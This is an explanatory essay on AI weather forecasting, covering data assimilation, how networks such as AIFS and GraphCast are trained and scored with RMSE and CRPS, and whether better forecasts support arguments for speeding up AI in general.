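# AI weather forecasting as evidence about the benefits of AI

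## How weather forecasts are made, scored and now learned from data

AI weather forecasting uses neural networks trained on decades of past weather data. Older forecasting programs solve the equations that describe the atmosphere. The first networks able to forecast the whole globe for days ahead appeared in 2022, and by 2025 weather agencies were running them every day alongside the older programs. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, reports that the networks match or beat the older programs on most headline scores, though the evidence on extreme weather is divided.

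Executives and commentators cite these gains as a sign of what AI in general can bring, and sometimes as a reason to deploy it faster. That argument conflates three questions: whether forecasts are more accurate, whether anyone is better off because of them, and whether AI as a whole should speed up. Even on accuracy, a table of scores gives an incomplete picture, because the networks do only some of the many steps in making a forecast, and each of the usual scores favours a particular kind of forecast.

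### From a measurement to a decision

Weather forecasts start with observations, most of them from satellites and the rest from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that produces global forecasts for its member states, receives about 800 million observations a day. About 60 million of them pass quality control and become available to its forecasting system, according to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026).

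These measurements are patchy and often indirect. Satellites record radiation, from which meteorologists must infer temperature and humidity, and large parts of the ocean have no surface instruments. So the weather centre fills the gaps with a short forecast from its previous run and corrects that forecast towards the observations. This procedure, called data assimilation, produces the analysis, which is the best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere worldwide.

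How far an observation moves the estimate depends on the likely error in the observation and in the short forecast. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes one scheme for temperature near the ground, with a typical error of 1.5 degrees for the short forecast and 2 degrees for a station reading. A lone station's reading then gets a weight of 1.5² / (1.5² + 2²), or 0.36. If the short forecast is 10 degrees and the station reads 12, the analysis is 10.7. The scheme rejects any reading more than 7.5 degrees from the short forecast. For the atmosphere as a whole, ECMWF uses a more elaborate method, 4D-Var, which adjusts the starting state until a short model run fits the observations from a window of several hours.

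A forecast model starts from the analysis and computes the weather for the coming days. Because small errors in the starting state grow, weather centres run the model many times with slightly different starts. This set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and the weather is hard to predict where its members diverge. Post-processing then applies statistical corrections for known faults, such as a model running a degree too cold in one valley. A forecaster at a national weather service compares several models and decides whether to issue a warning. Users then decide how to act. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* that the right action depends on how the probability of the event compares with a user's own ratio of the cost of protection to the potential loss, so no single forecast can suit everyone.

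Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, shows forecasting as four stages: observations, data assimilation, forecast model, and post-processing with dissemination. In ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), machine learning replaces only the forecast model. The satellites, the analysis, the forecaster and the warning stay the same. According to Magnusson of ECMWF, the ensemble version of AIFS starts from the same set of slightly altered analyses as the physics-based ensemble.

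### How a physics-based model steps forward

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. The equations of motion, heat and moisture give the rate at which each value is changing. The program multiplies that rate by a short interval of time and adds the result to the current value, which gives the state of the atmosphere a few minutes later. It repeats the calculation from the new state, hundreds or thousands of times, until it reaches the forecast time.

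The time step has to be short, because if a gust or a pressure wave crosses more than about one box in a single step, the arithmetic becomes unstable and the run fails. Halving the width of the boxes therefore takes about eight times as much computing, since there are four times as many columns of air and twice as many steps. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) gives the same figure. ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) now runs with boxes about 9 km wide. Thunderstorm clouds are often smaller than that, so the model can represent them only through approximate formulas, which are a lasting source of error.

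Forecasts made this way improved slowly and steadily. Better observations, assimilation and formulas, along with faster computers, added roughly one day of useful lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks) per decade. At that rate, a six-day forecast today would be about as good as a five-day forecast ten years ago. Messori and colleagues treat this rate of improvement as the trend that neural networks broke from in 2022.

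### How a network learns the same step

A machine-learning weather model also moves forward in steps, but it learns the rule for each step from examples. Nearly all the examples come from one dataset, ERA5, which ECMWF made by running a single version of its assimilation system over historical observations back to 1940. Such a reconstruction is called a reanalysis. ERA5 has hourly states on a grid of about 31 km, and because the version never changes, a shift in the data is less likely to be a by-product of new software. In 2020 a public benchmark, WeatherBench, set which years to train on, which to test on and what to measure, so Nvidia, Huawei, Google DeepMind and others could compare the models they produced from 2022 on.

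*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how ECMWF trained its own model in two phases. In the first, the network receives two states of the atmosphere from ERA5, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours later. A loss function turns the mismatch between the prediction and the ERA5 state into one number, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights to lower it. ECMWF repeated this 260,000 times, with 16 examples each time, on data from 1979 to 2022. At four states a day, those 44 years contain about 64,000 states, which is not many for a network of this kind.

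Developers also have to decide how much each weather variable counts in the loss. Moldovan and colleagues set the multipliers by trial and error, such as 12 for the height of pressure surfaces, 6 for temperature above the surface and 0.025 for total rainfall. The multipliers partly even out differences between variables, but they are still choices that affect what the network learns to forecast well.

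The network forecasts six hours ahead, then uses that forecast as the input for the next one. A ten-day forecast takes 40 such steps, and a fifteen-day forecast takes 60. Small errors would accumulate over these steps, so the second phase trains the network on chains of its own forecasts, which start at one step and lengthen to 12 steps, or 72 hours. For this phase ECMWF switched from ERA5 to its operational analyses of 2016 to 2022, which are closer to the data the network receives in daily use. Training took about three days on a European supercomputer. A ten-day forecast then takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

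This procedure includes no laws of physics, and as a result an earlier version of AIFS forecast negative rainfall in some places and more rain from convective showers than total rain in others. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that cuts off impossible values during training. This also improved the rain forecasts, perhaps because the network no longer had to learn to output exactly zero on dry days.

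### Squared error and the average forecast

The loss in that recipe is the squared error, and the most common score for finished forecasts is its close relative, the root mean square error (RMSE). To compute it, take the difference between forecast and outcome at every point, square the differences, average them and take the square root:

RMSE = √( average of (forecast − observed)² )

Squaring the errors gives large ones extra weight. Three errors of 2 degrees have an RMSE of 2.0 degrees, while errors of 1, 1 and 4 degrees, which also average 2 degrees, have an RMSE of 2.45 degrees.

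Squaring the errors can also reward a forecast of weather that cannot happen. Suppose a storm with winds of 20 metres per second will strike either town A or town B, with equal chances, while the other town stays calm. A forecast of the storm in town A has no error half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 20 in both towns and its squared errors add up to 800, so the average is 400. A forecast of 10 in both towns is wrong by 10 in each whatever happens, so its squared errors always add up to 200. That is half the average of the first forecast, even though a half-strength storm in both towns is impossible.

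Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average of all the outcomes that could follow from its starting point, so its maps grow smoother the further ahead it forecasts. This smoothing also gives the network an advantage in comparisons based on RMSE. It matters most for extreme weather, where the peak values are the most important part of the forecast.

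### Scoring and training an ensemble

The remedy is to forecast several outcomes and grade the set. The usual grade is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how close a whole probability forecast came to what happened; lower is better. For an ensemble it has a simple form:

CRPS = (average distance from the members to the observation) − ½ × (average distance between the members)

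If three ensemble members forecast 28, 30 and 32 degrees and the observed temperature is 31, their distances from the observation are 3, 1 and 1, which average 1.67. The second term is half the average distance between members. Pairing every member with every member, itself included, gives nine pairs, whose distances add up to 16 and average 1.78, so the second term is 0.89. The CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78. A single forecast of 30 has no spread to subtract, so its CRPS is its error, 1.0. The ensemble scores better even though its middle member is also 30.

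A wide spread does not improve the score by itself. Members at 21, 31 and 41 have the observed value in the middle but still score 2.22, because the outer two are too far from it. An ensemble gets the best expected score when its spread matches the real uncertainty. Developers often use a "fair" variant that leaves out the pairing of each member with itself, so that it does not penalize small ensembles for their size. In the first example it gives 0.33.

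In the two-town example, smoothing no longer improves the score under CRPS. Forecasting the storm in one town scores 10 per town on average, and so does forecasting a half-strength storm in both. An ensemble of two members, one with the storm in each town, does better, with a score of 5.

Developers have two main ways to produce such ensembles with a network. One is diffusion, the method used in image generators and in Google DeepMind's GenCast. In training, developers add random noise to the true next state of the weather, and the network learns to recover the clean version, given the weather that came before. To forecast, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages until a plausible weather map remains. Starting from different noise produces a different map, and each map is one member of the ensemble.

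The other way is to use CRPS as the loss. The network receives random numbers along with the weather and produces a few forecasts from the same start, which the loss scores together. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes ECMWF's version, in which each member needs only one pass through the network per six-hour step, while diffusion needs several. The resulting maps kept a realistic amount of variation even in long runs. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's current model, which uses the same idea to produce 64 members out to 15 days. Its loss scores each variable at each place separately, so it doesn't directly measure whether the wind in one town fits the pressure in the next.

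### The tie to the analysis, and attempts to cut it

Whatever loss function they were trained with, nearly all the machine-learning models in daily use start from an analysis made by a physics-based system, and they learned from a reanalysis made by the same kind of system. In April 2026, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues still described the operational AIFS as having a hard dependency on 4D-Var (*AI-Direct Observation Prediction*).

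Two episodes at ECMWF show how closely AIFS is tied to the data it is trained on and started from. In 2025 a new version of the IFS changed the soil moisture in the starting states, and AIFS began to produce blobs of rain far from any weather system. The network had learned a link between wet soil and rain, and it was wrongly predicting rain from wet soil. ECMWF corrected the starting data and, as Pinnington recounts, retrained the model with less weight on soil moisture. The IFS upgrade of May 2026 made the analysis more accurate, yet ECMWF (2026) found that AIFS forecasts from the better analysis were significantly worse and recovered only after the model was retrained on the new analyses. A network adapts to the characteristics of its source data, including the flaws. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) lists some of the differences between ERA5 and today's operational analysis that a network has to handle.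 ERA5 has a 31 km grid and takes its sea temperatures from an external source, while the operational analysis has a 9 km grid and updates the ocean along with the atmosphere.

ERA5 used less than 5% of the available observations, according to Boucher and colleagues. They also cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that a better forecast model could add one to two days of useful lead time, and better starting conditions four to five. If that is roughly right, machine learning has so far replaced the step with less room for improvement. The newest analysis is also always between 6 and 12 hours old, according to Rasp and colleagues, because global centres produce one every six hours and need time to publish it. Their model still starts from the analysis but also takes in fresh satellite images, so it can issue a new forecast every hour.

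A more radical approach skips the analysis and trains a network to predict future observations from past ones. ECMWF had been exploring the idea for about a year when it described one such model in *GraphDOP* (2024). In June 2025 Burrows (2025), also of ECMWF, still saw many deficiencies relative to the IFS and AIFS, though some surface scores were comparable. Half a year later, *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphDOP with the IFS at equal resolution for June 2022, over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. GraphDOP's error for temperature two metres above the ground started at 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the IFS, and stayed lower until day four. Higher up, the two were equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was more accurate. GraphDOP did worse in winter months.

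A successor that learned from about forty years of observations, AIFS-DOP, came closer. Rivera, a former forecaster at Spain's weather service, calls it a notable advance in *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones* (2026) and competitive with the IFS on several measures, but points out that the test covered one year in 2021 and 2022, at a resolution of about 100 km, against the IFS of that time. Since then ECMWF has connected models of this type to its live data. The prototype described in ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) uses the latest 30 hours of observations and can deliver a forecast within minutes of the last one arriving. It predicted the storm Boelo of 24 and 25 October three days ahead, which Rivera finds encouraging but no substitute for systematic testing. It also produced several small low-pressure systems that did not exist when a few buoys reported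 false pressures. ECMWF fixed this by checking new readings against the model's own previous forecast, as the old assimilation system already did.

Other groups report similarly mixed results. In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, a Microsoft-led team (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used observations alone to beat the main American short-range model on most near-surface measures up to 18 hours ahead. But their model covers one region at a time, and its errors grew along the Canadian border, where weather enters from outside that region. For longer-range forecasts, Almeida and colleagues built an ensemble from Aardvark Weather, a single network that replaces the whole chain from raw observations to local forecasts. The ensemble's CRPS was 71% worse than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at day one, and still 9 to 17% worse at day ten.

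By late 2026, forecasting from observations alone works and is sometimes more accurate near the ground, but it has not replaced the analysis in global forecasting. Relying on it would also make forecasts more vulnerable to a satellite failure or a change in the observing network, a risk that *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* raises. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that AIFS-DOP reconstructed 42 years of past weather in one working day, but that ECMWF still intends ERA5 and its successor ERA6 to remain the trusted source of training data for AI models.

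## Three conclusions people draw from better forecasts

People who accept that machine learning has improved weather forecasts disagree about what that means for AI. Some take the gains as proof that AI already helps people and that slowing it down would mean losing benefits. Others agree that the benefit is real but expect it to reach few people without warnings, money and working institutions. A third group credits the gains to specialised AI, which is built for one task, and denies that they can justify general-purpose AI such as the large language models behind chatbots.

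### Forecasts as a reason to move faster

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has used forecasts to make the case for AI at two international summits. In *The AI Action Summit* (2025), a speech in Paris, he mentioned Google's flood forecasts, which cover more than 100 countries and 700 million people up to seven days ahead, and wildfire maps that had reached 30 million people in a year. These tools predict river flooding and track fires rather than forecast the weather, although the flood forecasts use weather forecasts as an input. Pichai listed them alongside AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and a plan for six million free eye screenings in India and Thailand.

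Pichai then warned that such results are "not automatic or guaranteed" and asked for four things: more companies that build and adopt AI, more infrastructure, training for workers, and bold action on the most transformative uses. He argued that regulation should address risks "without stymying innovation". His line near the end, "The biggest risk could be missing out", best sums up the view that delay is harmful.

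*No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (2026), Pichai's speech in New Delhi, mentions a weather model. Under the heading "Act bold", Pichai argued for boldness on the grounds that AI can improve billions of lives. One of his examples was that the Indian government had sent AI-based forecasts to millions of farmers facing the monsoon, which he said was "possible in part because of our Neural GCM model". NeuralGCM is a Google model that combines a solver for the equations of the atmosphere with neural networks. The forecasts take up two sentences, between a medical project in El Salvador and a language project in Ghana.

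Pichai opened the same speech with Google's $15 billion of investment in India, including a gigawatt-scale data-centre hub. He gave no reason to think that farmers' forecasts depend on a hub of that size. The connection is that both are AI, which Pichai treats as one thing. In Paris he called it "a truly general purpose technology" that every sector would use in its own way. On that view, a good monsoon forecast counts in favour of the whole technology, including the data centres.

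Google DeepMind staff make a longer version of the argument in *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). They begin by observing that it takes ever more researchers to produce a breakthrough, while productivity growth has slowed in much of the world. They believe that deep learning can "compress the time that future scientific progress would otherwise require". They see an imperative to use AI in five areas of science, one of which is the modelling of complex systems, including weather. They write that DeepMind's 2023 model beat physics-based models on accuracy and speed for forecasts up to ten days ahead. They add that their weather team knew blurry forecasts can score well, so after testing the model on more than 1,300 measures, it also checked how well the model predicted cyclone tracks and the bands of moist air that cause floods.

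Griffin and colleagues also cite weather forecasting when they discuss the environmental costs of AI. They expect the emissions from running AI to be minor next to the effects of its applications, and they give Hurricane Beryl in 2024 as an example. DeepMind's model predicted seven days ahead that Beryl would come ashore in Texas, while other models pointed to Mexico until three days before. Four extra days gives a coastal city much more time to prepare. But this is one storm, chosen after the event, and it has little to do with emissions, since a better hurricane forecast protects people without removing any carbon from the air. Their other weather example is more relevant. Google scientists predicted where humid air would form so that pilots could avoid leaving condensation trails, which add to warming.

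Griffin and colleagues propose a public list of scientific problems suited to AI with a global fund behind it, a network of observatories for scientific data, AI training for science students, and more research on how scientists use AI. These policies would speed up the use of AI in science, but not necessarily AI as a whole.

The bluntest claims about the harm of delaying AI come from writers who don't discuss weather. James Pethokoukis ends *AI acceleration*, an issue of the newsletter Faster, please!, by warning that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." He draws on an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Philip Trammell of Stanford University. In the model, speed affects the risk of human extinction in two ways. A society that moves quickly spends less time in each dangerous phase of technology, so taking ten risky steps in five years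 exposes it to less risk than taking them in twenty. Growth also makes people richer, and richer people spend more on safety. Pethokoukis also reports a more cautious result by the economist Chad Jones, who finds that even unlimited wealth might not justify a risk of extinction unless AI also helps people live longer.

Arguments of this kind depend on comparing the lives AI might soon save and the income it might add with the risk that slower AI development would remove. Nearly all of the expected benefit comes from medicine and economic growth, so the arguments would hardly change if better weather forecasts turned out to be worth nothing.

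People who favor moving quickly on AI can point to better weather forecasts as a benefit that has already arrived, unlike future cures. Within a few years, neural networks improved forecasts faster than physics-based models had been improving them. Holding those networks back in 2022 would have left the public with the older forecasts for longer. In the strongest form of the argument, weather is an example of what happens when AI reaches a field, and many other fields may see similar gains.

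### What the argument needs

Pichai and Griffin and colleagues stop short of a full argument from forecasts to the pace of AI, and Pethokoukis never mentions forecasts. If we combine what they do claim, we get an argument with five premises:

1. The gains are real: in daily use, machine-learning models forecast the weather better than physics-based models do.
2. The gains hold when it matters, in hurricanes, heatwaves and weather with no precedent.
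3. The gains make people better off.
4. The benefit is larger than the costs that come with it.
5. The benefit depends on the general pace of AI, so that it comes later if AI as a whole slows down.

The conclusion is that slowing AI down has a price, part of which people pay in worse forecasts.

Evidence for one premise does little to support the next. A model can have the lowest average error and still miss the peak of a storm. It can also forecast the storm correctly without helping anyone, if the older forecast would have led to the same evacuation. Premise 3 is therefore about how much the new forecast improves on the one people would have had anyway. Weather forecasting is enormously valuable, but most of that value existed before 2022.

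For premise 4, we have to count the benefits and drawbacks of the same thing. If we are judging weather models alone, the drawbacks are small, since a model like AIFS trains in days and forecasts in minutes. If we are judging AI as a whole, the drawbacks include data centres, their power stations and whatever harm the technology does, and the benefits include protein structures, chatbots, weather forecasts and much else. It is a mistake to credit chatbots with a hurricane forecast or to blame a weather model for the emissions of chatbots.

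Better forecasts are relevant to how fast AI should advance only if premise 5 is true. Suppose that better forecasts are worth 100 million dollars a year to some country, and that slowing general-purpose AI by a year would set weather models back by one month. The slowdown would then cost the country a twelfth of 100 million dollars, or about 8 million, in lost forecast benefits. If weather models would improve just as fast anyway, that cost would be zero, however valuable the forecasts are. Someone who accepts the first four premises but doubts the fifth has good reason to want weather agencies to invest in machine learning, but the forecasts don't yet give them a reason to want larger language models.

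The argument also works only if all five premises are true. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be about 33% sure of all five.

### A benefit that depends on delivery

Economists who study forecasts value them by the decisions they change. If a farmer can spend 20 dollars to protect a crop worth 100, protection pays off on average whenever the chance of damage is above 20%. If a better model raises the forecast chance from 60% to 80%, the farmer protects the crop either way and gains nothing from the improvement. The new model helps only on days when it moves the forecast across 20%. Even then, the forecast has to arrive in time, and the farmer has to believe it and have the 20 dollars.

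The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes a broader argument in its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for AI projects. IFP writes that many benefits of AI "may not come quickly (or at all) by default". Some are public goods, which many people can use without paying, so companies have little reason to supply them. Others need large investments long before any return. Some obstacles have nothing to do with AI, such as slow drug approval, scientific data stuck in government computer systems, and grant rules under which lead researchers spend almost half their time on paperwork.

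Weather forecasting fits this account. A forecast is close to a textbook public good, since one person's use of it takes nothing away from anyone else, and public money paid for much of what made the new models possible, including ECMWF's ERA5 record. Pichai's own example also supports the account, because Google supplied the model and public bodies did the rest, including the Indian government, which sent the forecasts to farmers.

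IFP's foreword also gives a reason to be careful about generalizing from weather to other fields. IFP expects AI to move fastest in fields where computers can easily take in existing knowledge, and where people can check answers quickly and put new capabilities to use without delay. It expects slower progress in fields like particle physics, which has to wait for expensive experiments. Weather was an unusually easy case by these measures, because the networks had decades of consistent data to learn from, forecasts could be checked against the actual weather within days, and agencies already had the channels to publish the results. Few other fields start with all three advantages. IFP mentions a weather model only in a footnote, which lists Microsoft's Aurora among private projects on AI for science.

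Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar view from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies deeply but stayed under human control. They argue that a technology has its effect when people turn it into products and those products spread through the economy. Better capabilities are only the start of that process. For weather, this means that knowing when a network first beat a physics-based model does little to predict when, or whether, a fishing village will get a better storm warning.

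The technology companies agree with much of this. Pichai told the New Delhi summit that good outcomes were "neither guaranteed nor automatic", in nearly the same words he had used in Paris. Griffin and colleagues call the impact of their scientific models "far from guaranteed" and note that germ theory took a long time to spread. Pichai and IFP propose different remedies. Pichai wants more adoption, more infrastructure and rules that leave room for innovation. IFP wants governments to choose neglected projects and pay for them, as the United States did with the Human Genome Project and Covid vaccines, because it thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters as much as which ones arrive.

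IFP does not advocate slowing down, though. One of its four principles is "We shouldn't neglect the costs of stalled progress", and it faults many proposals on AI risk for neglecting them. A reader can accept everything IFP writes about incentives and still want AI to move quickly. But that reader can't conclude, just because AI can do something, that people will get the benefit if companies are left to get on with it.

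Better models can also remove some of the obstacles to delivery. Maria João Sousa, executive director of the non-profit Climate Change AI, points out in e-mc2.gr's *AI is guzzling energy for slop content* that very few places run physics-based weather models, because the computing costs too much. With a network that runs on one processor, a country that could never afford its own forecasting centre may be able to make its own forecasts and depend less on others to deliver them. It would still need someone to issue warnings, and people would still need the means to act on them.

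### A benefit that belongs to specialised AI

The third view starts from a complaint about the word "AI". Ketan Joshi, an analyst and writer on clean energy, gives the most detailed statement of it in *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), which tests the claim that AI will cut greenhouse gas emissions by more than it adds. Joshi examined eight prominent documents that make or support this claim: two chapters of a report by the International Energy Agency, a paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, four texts from Microsoft or its staff, and Google's environmental report for 2025. Joshi collected every claim in them that some use of AI reduces emissions, 154 in all, and sorted these by the type of AI and by the evidence offered.

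Of the 154 claims, 150 concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as models that predict electricity demand or recognise objects in images. The other four concerned consumer generative AI, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. All four came from one 2023 Microsoft document, and one was about an assistant that helps programmers write code faster. Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a verifiable and substantial cut in emissions.

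Both kinds of claims had weak evidence. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, even though Joshi recorded the strongest source when a claim had several. Another 29% cited corporate publications, 8% cited the media, other institutions or unpublished papers, and 36% cited nothing. Joshi had earlier traced one of the best-known figures, that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, to a 2021 blog post in which the consulting firm BCG extrapolated from its experience with clients. Google still used the figure in an April 2025 policy paper addressed to the European Union.

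Joshi concludes that companies present two different kinds of AI as if they were one. Generative AI will account for most of the growth in energy use. In the 2030 scenarios that Joshi cites from Schneider Electric, an energy technology company, it uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI. The climate benefits come almost entirely from traditional AI, so they cannot justify generative AI's emissions.

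This result may only partly carry over to weather forecasting, because Joshi counted claims about cutting emissions, and most of the value of a weather forecast lies in protecting people and property. The main count would cover claims about better wind forecasts for power grids (Joshi uses improved wind prediction as an example of traditional AI) but not claims about storm warnings. Joshi separately coded 18 claims about adapting to climate change, and none of them involved consumer generative AI. That agrees with the main result, but the sample is small and comes from documents written to make a point about emissions.

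The 97% is also a share of claims, not of benefits. The count treats all claims alike, though one large saving could outweigh a hundred small ones. A benefit can also be real even if no citation supports it. Weather forecasting has much better evidence than the average claim on Joshi's list, since Messori and colleagues had dozens of studies to review. Joshi's doubts about evidence are a weak objection to the claim that forecasts have improved, but a stronger one to claims about what the improvement is worth.

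In one example from the study, Google wrote that a tool which maps sunlight on roofs would help its partners cut about 6 million tonnes of emissions, some 6,000 times as much as running the tool produced. Joshi found in the footnotes that the 6 million tonnes were the lifetime savings from all the solar panels whose installation the tool had supported. Many of those households might have installed panels anyway. It is easy to make the same mistake with weather by crediting AI with every life that a hurricane warning saved, when the physics-based forecast would have saved most of them.

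The word "traditional" also fits weather models badly. Joshi's category includes any generative system with a narrow purpose, so a chatbot trained only on climate reports counts as traditional. DeepMind's GenCast is newer than ChatGPT and borrows its method from image generators, but it would still count as traditional because it does one job. The argument depends on the distinction between specialised and general-purpose systems, which Joshi defends by pointing to the difference in size and scale of use. The category also includes 17 claims where the type of AI was unclear, although Joshi judged that none of them involved a consumer chatbot. Leaving them out of the category would make the share 133 out of 154, or 86%.

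On the study's web page, Joshi thanks six organisations for their support: Beyond Fossil Fuels, Stand.earth, Climate Action Against Disinformation, Friends of the Earth U.S., the Green Screen Coalition and the Green Web Foundation. Most of them campaign against fossil fuels or for a cleaner internet, so they have an interest in the result, as Google and Microsoft have in theirs. Joshi has published the full list of coded claims, so anyone can check the sorting.

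Two people Joshi quotes had already made this point. One is David Rolnick, a McGill University computer scientist who co-founded Climate Change AI and was the lead author of a much-cited 2019 paper on how machine learning could help with climate change. Rolnick wrote on LinkedIn of being tired of the sales pitch that AI uses a lot of energy but also helps the climate, since the AI that helps is generally very different from the AI that uses the energy. "We can have the former without the latter," Rolnick added.

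Rolnick's slide presentation *AI and Climate Change* lists forecasting and the fast simulation of extreme weather among the useful applications of AI. One slide compares three kinds of model for interpreting satellite images. Language models such as ChatGPT, with around a trillion adjustable parameters, do not help. Standard image models, with about 100 million, help somewhat. Galileo, which a team including Rolnick designed for satellite data, has about one million parameters, works best and needs far fewer labelled examples. Rolnick still includes large models in the recommended approach, which combines "Lots of small, focused AI" with "Some big generative AI" and leaves room for tools that use no AI. Rolnick considers it a mistake to use language models for everything, even smaller ones.

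The journalist Karen Hao, author of the book *Empire of AI*, said in an interview that Joshi quotes, "The term AI is so vague that it's like the term transportation." A bicycle and a rocket are both transport, but the benefits of cycling do not justify building the rocket. Hao's objections to the largest systems go well beyond energy. In Democracy Now!'s broadcast interview *Empire of AI* (2026), Hao blames the way AI is developed today for "a lot of social, labor and environmental harms", including the exploitation of workers in Kenya and attempts to take fresh water from communities in Chile. On the podcast CRAFTED., Hao argued that smaller models strike a better balance between cost and benefit, and discussed how Māori people in New Zealand use AI to preserve their language.

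Others draw the same line between specialised and general-purpose AI because they fear losing control of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls on governments to prevent the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Aguirre proposes building "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that lack at least one of those three features and that people can reliably control. The chapter *Engineering the future* argues that such tools can deliver "(almost) everything humanity wants, without AGI". Systems for scientific prediction are a main example. They can outperform people at their one task, and they need far less computing than Aguirre's proposed limits would allow. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold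 took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023.

Aguirre admits that this path would delay some cures and calls that "a real cost", but argues that rushing is riskier than waiting. A disaster might be impossible to undo, whereas any great benefit that only AGI can provide would still be available once people know how to build it safely. Aguirre would have less to concede about weather forecasts than about medicine, since the forecasts come from the kind of system that the proposal leaves alone.

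Tool AI is a wider category than the specialised AI Joshi and Rolnick have in mind. It includes general systems at human level, and systems that answer questions on any subject but take no actions of their own. Some of those use a great deal of energy, so Aguirre would allow machines that Joshi would object to. All three believe that society can have the benefits of weather models without the largest general systems. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast of May 2026, Aguirre again argued for AI built for particular purposes, backed by legal liability and limits on access.

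Campaigners for a pause in AI development have also taken care to exclude specialised systems. PauseAI, one of the main campaign groups, wrote in an earlier version of its frequently asked questions that it wanted to halt "only the development of the largest general-purpose AI systems". The Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, and explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that this would not stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. Advocates of faster AI development who cite better hurricane forecasts against these campaigners are defending a kind of system that the campaigners have not opposed.

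There are two good answers to this view. The first is that the two kinds of AI share methods, chips and engineers. Several of the leading weather networks use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced for translating text and which is now the basis of large language models. If specialised models depend on advances made elsewhere, Rolnick's "former without the latter" may be harder to achieve than it sounds, at least in the long run. The second answer gives up the weather example. An advocate of speed can agree that forecasts need no chatbot and argue that the larger gains, in medicine and incomes, will come from general systems that can do many kinds of human work. A laboratory discovery needs trials, factories and clinics before it cures anyone, and a specialised model can help with only some of those steps. This may be right, but the case for speed then rests on benefits that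 are mostly in the future and loses the one that people can already measure.

### Where the views part

All three camps at least broadly accept premise 1, that the gains are real. The case for speed also depends on the other four premises.

IFP and the economists who study forecasting disagree with this argument at premise 3, that the gains make people better off. They think the premise can become true, but that this depends more on warnings, public money and institutions than on the next model. They can remain undecided about premise 5, the link to the general pace of AI, and IFP would like much of AI to move faster.

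Joshi, Rolnick, Hao and Aguirre reject premise 5 of the case for speed. They can accept that forecasts are better and that people benefit from them, because they think those benefits would continue if general-purpose AI slowed down. Joshi and Hao also reject premise 4, that the benefits exceed the costs, when the costs are those of AI as a whole.

No camp bases its argument on premise 2, that the gains hold in the worst weather. The people who disagree about that premise are mostly meteorologists.

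## How much more accurate routine forecasts have become

The three camps broadly accept that machine-learning models forecast the weather better than physics-based ones, but they seldom say by how much. The most quoted figures count wins on benchmarks from 2022 to 2024. Results from models in daily use are more informative, and they show that machine-learning models typically have errors 5 to 15% lower, so their forecasts stay equally accurate for between eight hours and a day longer. Wind near the ground is an exception, since physics-based forecasts are still more accurate in some comparisons.

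### What the benchmark counts measure

GraphCast, a Google DeepMind network, makes a single forecast for the next ten days. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) compared it with HRES, then ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast, on the weather of 2018. GraphCast had the lower root-mean-square error on 90.3% of 1,380 targets.

A target is one weather variable at one height and one lead time, such as the temperature 1.5 km up, three days ahead. Lam and colleagues used 69 combinations of variable and height, each at 20 lead times from 12 hours to ten days, for a total of 1,380 targets. For each target, they averaged each model's errors over the globe and about 730 forecasts, and counted the model with the lower average as more accurate.

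A narrow win counts as much as a wide one in the share of targets won. Suppose model A beats HRES by 0.5% on all 1,380 targets, while model B beats it by 20% on 1,000 targets and loses by 1% on the other 380. Model A scores 100% and model B scores 72%, though almost any user would prefer model B. GraphCast's lead was statistically significant on 89.9% of targets, but with 730 forecasts per target even a small difference can be significant.

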